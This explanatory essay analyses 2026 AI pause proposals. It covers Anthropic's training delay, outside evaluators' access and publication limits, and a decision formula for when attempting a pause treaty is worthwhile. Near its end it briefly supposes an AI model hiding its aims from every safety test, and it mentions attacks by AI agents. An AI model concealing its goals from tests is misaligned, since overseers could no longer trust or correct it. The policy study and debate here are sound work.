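The September essay does not seem to have slowed the industry's releases that fall. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 48 days later, on November 9. That pace looks about the same as in February, when Mowshowitz described the company's releases as a month or two apart. Google's pace looks faster, with four releases in about five weeks. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

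But launches lag behind changes in a company's pace. The models released that fall were probably well under way before September 12. METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Only 12 weeks separate the essay from December 5, so a company's decision in September to speed up or slow down might not show in its launches yet.

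The companies' spending and fundraising are also hard to interpret. Anthropic had already made its enormous computing commitments by the time it filed publicly to list its shares on October 26, and companies seldom arrange sums like that in six weeks. Anthropic, which had made the call to slow down, went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, more than any company before it had raised in a public offering. OpenAI, which had agreed with the call, had put off its own listing. Altman gave safety as his reason, but the company may have had others. The delay might ease the pressure on OpenAI to release models on an investor's schedule, although it can still raise money privately.

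Spending also rose steeply after the 2023 letter. But ChatGPT had started that boom less than four months earlier, and it is a much more likely cause than the letter, which nobody followed.

The September essay may have changed how secretive AI companies are, since it brought outsiders into Anthropic and OpenAI. If companies also follow Musk's suggestion and hold back their best models, the public will know less about what exists, and regulators and independent researchers will have to rely on whoever has inside access.

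Hostility may matter as much as speed, because Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts a more dangerous race when competitors dislike each other more. Amodei's essay gave Chinese newspapers another reason to accuse American companies of trying to hold China back. But China had complained about export controls long before, and its officials still attended the talks and agreed to the incident channel. American politicians who opposed regulation did not change their minds. The only visible shift in Washington was the accord, which added a little oversight, and attacks by AI agents over the summer had given the administration a separate reason for that.

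### What evaluators got in practice

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets to rivals. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

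Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and its position appears to have softened within days. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

By October 15, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms for three levels of access.

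| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval, though Anthropic can remove some details |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Much the same as at the second level |

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. It can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but concluded it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect even when they have nothing shameful to hide.

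METR had more access than outsiders usually get for its November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress, a project that began before the September promise and was separate from it. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

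He has a point, since publishing a recipe would be the most direct form of diffusion. But withholding it means the public has to trust METR's judgment, and a rival company or government has even less reason to do so. If two American companies and a friendly nonprofit had to argue for weeks over who could publish what, reaching a similar agreement with Chinese inspectors under a pause treaty would probably take much longer.

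### The delay of November 2026

The second part of Amodei's essay came out on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's listing. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. It would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training.

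This is the clearest sign so far of a developer slowing down after a public call. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's formula, six weeks is roughly three-quarters of the time a company two months ahead of an equal rival could stop completely before losing its lead.

The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. At 1.9 times its old rate, the company made about 47 weeks of extra progress in a year. Six weeks at the new rate equals a little over 11 weeks at the old one, so even stopping all research for six weeks would have cancelled only about a quarter of the extra progress. Delaying one training run cancels less, because the rest of the research continues.

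Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify any of it, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. Anthropic had also already told investors in the October filing about a postponement of "more than a month" to protect the new model from theft. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The stock rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy it that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little.

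Anthropic's lobbying also made its intentions harder to judge. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let officials ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the full text leaked, Anthropic said it would revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law.

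OpenAI published its own appeal on the same day as Amodei. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and invited other laboratories to promise the same. They did not specify a threshold, a date or who would enforce the promise. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI start-up, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

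Amodei wants Congress to turn the 14 days into a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer in the country. In Gan's comparison of policies, a similar model lag either raised global risk or barely lowered it while a foreign follower kept racing. Amodei would combine the wait with export controls, which should reduce that problem by slowing the follower.

For now the rule binds only one company, and that company decides which research counts as making models safer, which is exempt, and which counts as making them more capable. METR's six employees at Anthropic are well placed to check which jobs use a new model during its first two weeks. Anthropic has not announced that anyone will check this or publish the results.

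## How can a failed attempt be compared with no attempt?

A government deciding whether to negotiate a pause has to judge whether the possible gain justifies the chance of failure. It needs rough estimates of three risks and of how likely a treaty is to succeed.

### When is trying worth it?

Let R0 be the risk of catastrophe if nobody attempts a pause, Rs the risk if a treaty works, and Rf the risk if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, the risk of trying is

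*p* × Rs + (1 − *p*) × Rf.

If failure is worse than the baseline, trying lowers the risk only when

*p* > (Rf − R0) ÷ (Rf − Rs).

The next table uses invented numbers, with a baseline risk of 30%.

| Risk if the treaty fails | Chance of success needed if a working treaty cuts risk to 10% | Chance needed if it cuts risk only to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | None | None |
| 32% | 9% | 29% |
| 35% | 20% | 50% |
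| 45% | 43% | 75% |

In the 35% row, failure adds five percentage points of risk and success removes 20, so trying breaks even when failure is four times as likely as success. In the first row, risk is lower than the baseline even if the treaty fails, so trying is better no matter how small the chance of success.

Critics must therefore show not only that failure would do harm, but also that the harm would be large compared with what success would save or that success is very unlikely.

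### Rushing before the limits begin

The mere prospect of a treaty can do harm. If developers expect limits next year, they have a reason to rush to finish any work the limits would prohibit. The nuclear powers rushed to finish tests in this way before their 1958 moratorium.

Climate economists call a similar effect the green paradox. A carbon tax that starts in a few years will reduce what mine owners earn from coal then, so they have less reason to save it for later. They sell more now, the price falls, and people burn more coal before the tax starts.

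The best test is an American climate bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2009. It would have capped carbon emissions from 2013, but the Senate's version collapsed in April 2010 after Senator Graham unexpectedly withdrew over a weekend. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2013) found that coal prices then rose by $1.30 a ton, which suggests the prospect of the bill had been holding them down. Lemoine concluded that passing the bill would have reduced total emissions, but that the failed attempt probably increased them.

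The increase was small. In the published version of his paper, Lemoine (2017) estimated that the process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 0.2% of what the United States emits in a year. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, compared oil prices with daily betting-market odds that the bill would pass. They found that oil prices fell when the odds rose, and estimated that the debate increased oil use by one to three days of world consumption. They note that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened around the time Graham walked out, which makes Lemoine's result harder to interpret.

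At the high end of the oil estimate, the failed bill may have added about 100 million tons of carbon dioxide in total. Suppose passing it would have prevented 10 billion tons, less than two years of American emissions. By the formula, the attempt was worthwhile if the bill had more than a 1% chance of passing.

A rush could do more harm in AI. If it brought dangerous systems a month closer, leaving a month less for safety research, a 30% risk would rise to about 32% at the research productivity Gan assumes. Bringing them three months closer would raise the risk to 37%, and a treaty would then need at least a 26% chance of success to be worth attempting.

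But a company that already spends all the money it can raise on chips has little left to speed up with. There was also little sign of a rush after the calls for a pause between 2023 and 2026, though nobody then expected binding limits soon.

Countries might still rush to buy chips before a treaty took effect, even if they doubted that it would. In the model in *Announcing Climate Policy* (Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, 2010), announcing a carbon tax raises emissions before the tax starts, even when households doubt the government will carry it out. Negotiators could weaken the incentive to buy early by basing each country's quota on the chips it had before talks began, so that buying more would not increase its quota.

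### Fourteen ways to backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the fullest list of ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The table groups all 14 by when they could happen.

| When | Possible harms |
|---|---|
| Even if nobody pauses | People stop believing those who warned of a catastrophe that did not come; the campaign draws governments' attention to AI's strategic value; AI companies unite against safety researchers; some campaigners become violent and opinion polarizes; governments pass rules that add paperwork but not safety |
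| During a pause | Work moves to less careful developers; an exemption for national security shifts it to the military; members cheat or accuse one another of cheating; a recession increases conflict; the world spends longer exposed to existing AI and other dangers; enforcement makes governments more authoritarian |
| After a pause | Progress rebounds dangerously; people decide that the pause came too early and refuse another |
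| If it never ends | The world loses the benefits of superintelligence |

Bostrom lists many risks but gives no probabilities, so the total risk could still be small. He also names possible benefits of failed calls for a pause, such as more money for safety research as an acceptable alternative.

A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called most of the list strawmen. The commenter thought people might well have found a pause pointless in 2023 but were unlikely to in 2026. Critics of the list also say that campaigners are not to blame for companies playing down the risks, because companies already do so. If so, that harm would occur without an attempt too, and should not count against trying.

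Another reply is that governments control nuclear material without running a global police state. The comparison supports a short pause better than a long one. As chips and algorithms improve, developers can train a dangerous model on less hardware, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor much smaller computers.

The weakest reply is that many entries apply only to a failed pause, so a successful one would avoid them. The formula includes Rf because nobody can guarantee in advance that a pause will succeed.

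### Does waiting cost lives?

Most of Bostrom's paper is about the people who would die while a successful pause delayed superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could cure aging and most diseases. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, which means a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A five-year delay would then give each person about a 12% chance of dying before the benefits arrived.

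Adding those deaths to the invented example makes a successful treaty less attractive. If a five-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 10%, a person's chance of dying from either cause is about 21%. If failure brings no delay and a 35% risk of catastrophe, the treaty needs a 35% chance of success to be worth attempting, compared with 20% before.

This calculation counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that it ignores future generations, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse it as the whole answer. For anyone who gives great weight to future generations, a five-year delay matters little compared with the risk of extinction, so the required chance falls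 back toward 20%.

### Lost support and lost trust

Politicians have limited time and influence. If they use both on a treaty that fails, they may have less left for a weaker law, on testing or audits, that could have passed. The no-attempt baseline should include whatever that law would have achieved. But a demand for a pause can make an audit requirement look moderate, so a failed campaign could help to pass one.

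Polarized opinion would do more lasting damage. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and one party almost never holds that many seats. If support for a pause became partisan, the opposing party could block ratification for years. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it.

Failure also changes the chance of a later agreement. Suppose the risk is 35% if governments never agree to a pause and 15% if they agree to one later. With a 25% chance of a later agreement, the baseline risk is 30%.

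| Effect of failing now | Chance of a later treaty | Risk after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Governments become less willing to try | 10% | 33% |
| No change | 25% | 30% |
| Governments learn how to do better | 40% | 27% |

If a treaty that worked now would cut the risk to 10%, an attempt would need at least a 13% chance of success to avoid raising the overall risk in the first row, while in the last row it would not raise the risk even if it were certain to fail.

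The collapse of the nuclear test moratorium made Kennedy wary of uninspected pauses, but the test-ban talks also produced the partial ban he later signed. In AI, the failure of the 2023 pause letter did not stop Amodei from asking for a slowdown in 2026.

Losing trust in a rival can help a government if the rival always meant to cheat, because it is better to discover this during negotiations than halfway through a pause. The harm comes when each side wrongly concludes that the other would have cheated, because in a trust dilemma, two states that would both have kept their word then race instead. Such mistakes are more likely if talks end in public accusations than if they end over a technical question, such as how many inspections to allow.

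### What can a failed attempt leave behind?

What researchers learn about safety during a pause remains useful after the treaty collapses. Suppose a failed pause delays dangerous systems by three months while safety research continues. If that research is as productive as Gan assumes and there is no rebound after the collapse, a 30% risk would fall to about 24%. That gain would disappear if developers had rushed for three months before the pause began.

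Inspection tools can also outlast a failed attempt. In Gan's model, a mutual pause lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper, so a failed attempt that paid for better tools could help the next treaty hold.

Contacts between governments could be useful even without another treaty. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that arms control survived the Cold War less through treaties than through channels that kept rivals from misreading each other. It recommends a direct line for incidents in which an automated system raises an alarm. Both sides can benefit from such a line without trusting each other. Each time both respect a small restraint, they have more reason to try a larger one.

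Negotiators also learn what the other side wants. For example, China might accept inspectors who count chips but refuse to let them read research logs. The United States would then know where a narrower agreement was possible.

Governments could do some of this without negotiating a pause. They can fund inspection research now, and the United States and China have already agreed to set up an incident channel. Only what the attempt adds should lower Rf.

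### What if a pause never ends?

Some critics worry that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, and that humanity would then never get the cures and wealth that safe superintelligence might bring. This is a risk of a successful attempt, so it raises Rs in the formula, not Rf.

If someone considers a permanent ban as bad as a catastrophe and sees a 20% chance that a working pause would become permanent, their Rs rises from 10% to 28%. If Rf is 35%, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt then rises from 20% to 71%. If the chance of permanence is above 22%, a working pause looks worse than the baseline, and an attempt isn't justified however likely it is to succeed. Few people would rate a ban that badly, though, since a later generation could reverse a ban but not extinction.

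Bostrom compares the danger of endless delay to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Whenever the restart date arrived, the immediate risk would seem worse than a little more delay. This could happen even if each person were consistent, because those in charge could keep being replaced by others young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it if an international body has broad discretion over the restart date.

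Some past pauses became permanent, while others ended. Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months in 2011 and never restarted them. Biologists lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments after agreeing on safety rules. An AI pause could also become permanent if restarting required proof of safety, because a model might hide its aims from every available test.

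A pause could collapse or become permanent, and measures against one risk can worsen the other. Making withdrawal difficult reduces the chance of an early collapse but also makes the pause harder to end once it is no longer needed.

### Which kind of failure matters most?

Rf is an average over the ways a treaty could fail, weighted by how likely each is. The next table gives invented estimates for a supporter and a critic of attempting a treaty. Both expect most failed attempts to end without an agreement, which seems reasonable given that neither government would agree even to slow down in 2026.

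| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Supporter's estimate of the risk | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never agreed | 70% | 29% | 32% |
| Too few members | 15% | 27% | 40% |
| Secretly broken | 5% | 28% | 50% |
| Ends early | 10% | 22% | 42% |
| Average | 100% | 28% | 35% |

The supporter would attempt a treaty at any chance of success, while the critic would want at least a 20% chance. They disagree most about secret violations, but those are so rare in this example that cutting the critic's estimate for them from 50% to 30% would lower the average by only one percentage point. Cutting the estimate for talks that never produce an agreement from 32% to 30% would lower the average by more.

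Much of the argument about failed treaties concerns cheating and rebounds, which can happen only after governments have signed something. If most attempts end before that, it matters more whether unsuccessful talks speed up the race. The best evidence comes from the calls for a pause since 2023, which show little effect in either direction. Formal talks between governments could have a larger effect.

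The shares would change as negotiations advanced. Once the United States and China had signed, the first kind of failure could no longer happen, and the decision whether to continue would depend mostly on the estimates for cheating and early collapse.

A government might also care about its own power, not only the risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to a treaty while its rival cheats loses power, so it could judge the harm from failure to be greater than a neutral observer would.

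### Choosing terms with failure in mind

The treaty that would do the most good if it worked is not always the best one to attempt. The next table compares two invented proposals, again with a baseline risk of 30%.

| | Long pause | Short pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if it works | 10% | 20% |
| Risk if it fails | 40% | 31% |
| Chance of success needed | 33% | 9% |
| Actual chance of success | 20% | 40% |
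| Overall risk of trying | 34% | 27% |

The short pause achieves half as much as the long pause when it works, but it is easier to complete and leaves fewer unused chips if it collapses. Attempting the short pause lowers the overall risk, while attempting the long one raises it.

Review dates let governments stop before an agreement becomes impossible to keep. In Gan's main example, where cooperation is possible only until month 18.9, the agreement would still be worth keeping at a month-12 review. A review at month 18 would leave less than a month to make monitoring cheaper or begin a planned restart. Without reviews, the governments might not learn that the agreement had stopped working until one of them broke it.

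A treaty also needs to specify what a pause is for. Anthropic called for a pause without saying what alignment research would have to achieve before development could safely resume, according to a commentary published by the National University of Singapore. If the parties cannot agree in advance on what the research must achieve, one may declare the work finished while the other accuses it of breaking the treaty.

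Gan describes one possible sequence, in which a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at its old pace. In the main scenario, 7.5 months of safety research would be enough to keep the later danger below about 1% a month. Customers would lose about 4% of the value they would otherwise get from the lab's services over five years. If safety research were less productive than Gan assumes, the lab would need longer, so a fixed restart date could come too soon.

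It matters whether a pause expires or continues by default. If it expires unless both governments renew it, one impatient government can end it, but it is unlikely to become permanent. If it continues until both agree to stop, one cautious government can prolong it indefinitely. A compromise would be to let the pause expire by default but require a gradual restart, with inspectors staying until the restart is complete.

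Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development, once researchers can study a system close to the one they mean to release. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level at that point, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. Gan's model supports late pauses less strongly because it includes the danger of keeping a powerful AI model in use during the wait, whereas Bostrom's main calculations place the danger from AI at release. A late pause is therefore safer if developers can contain the new model securely, and governments would need to check this before agreeing to wait.
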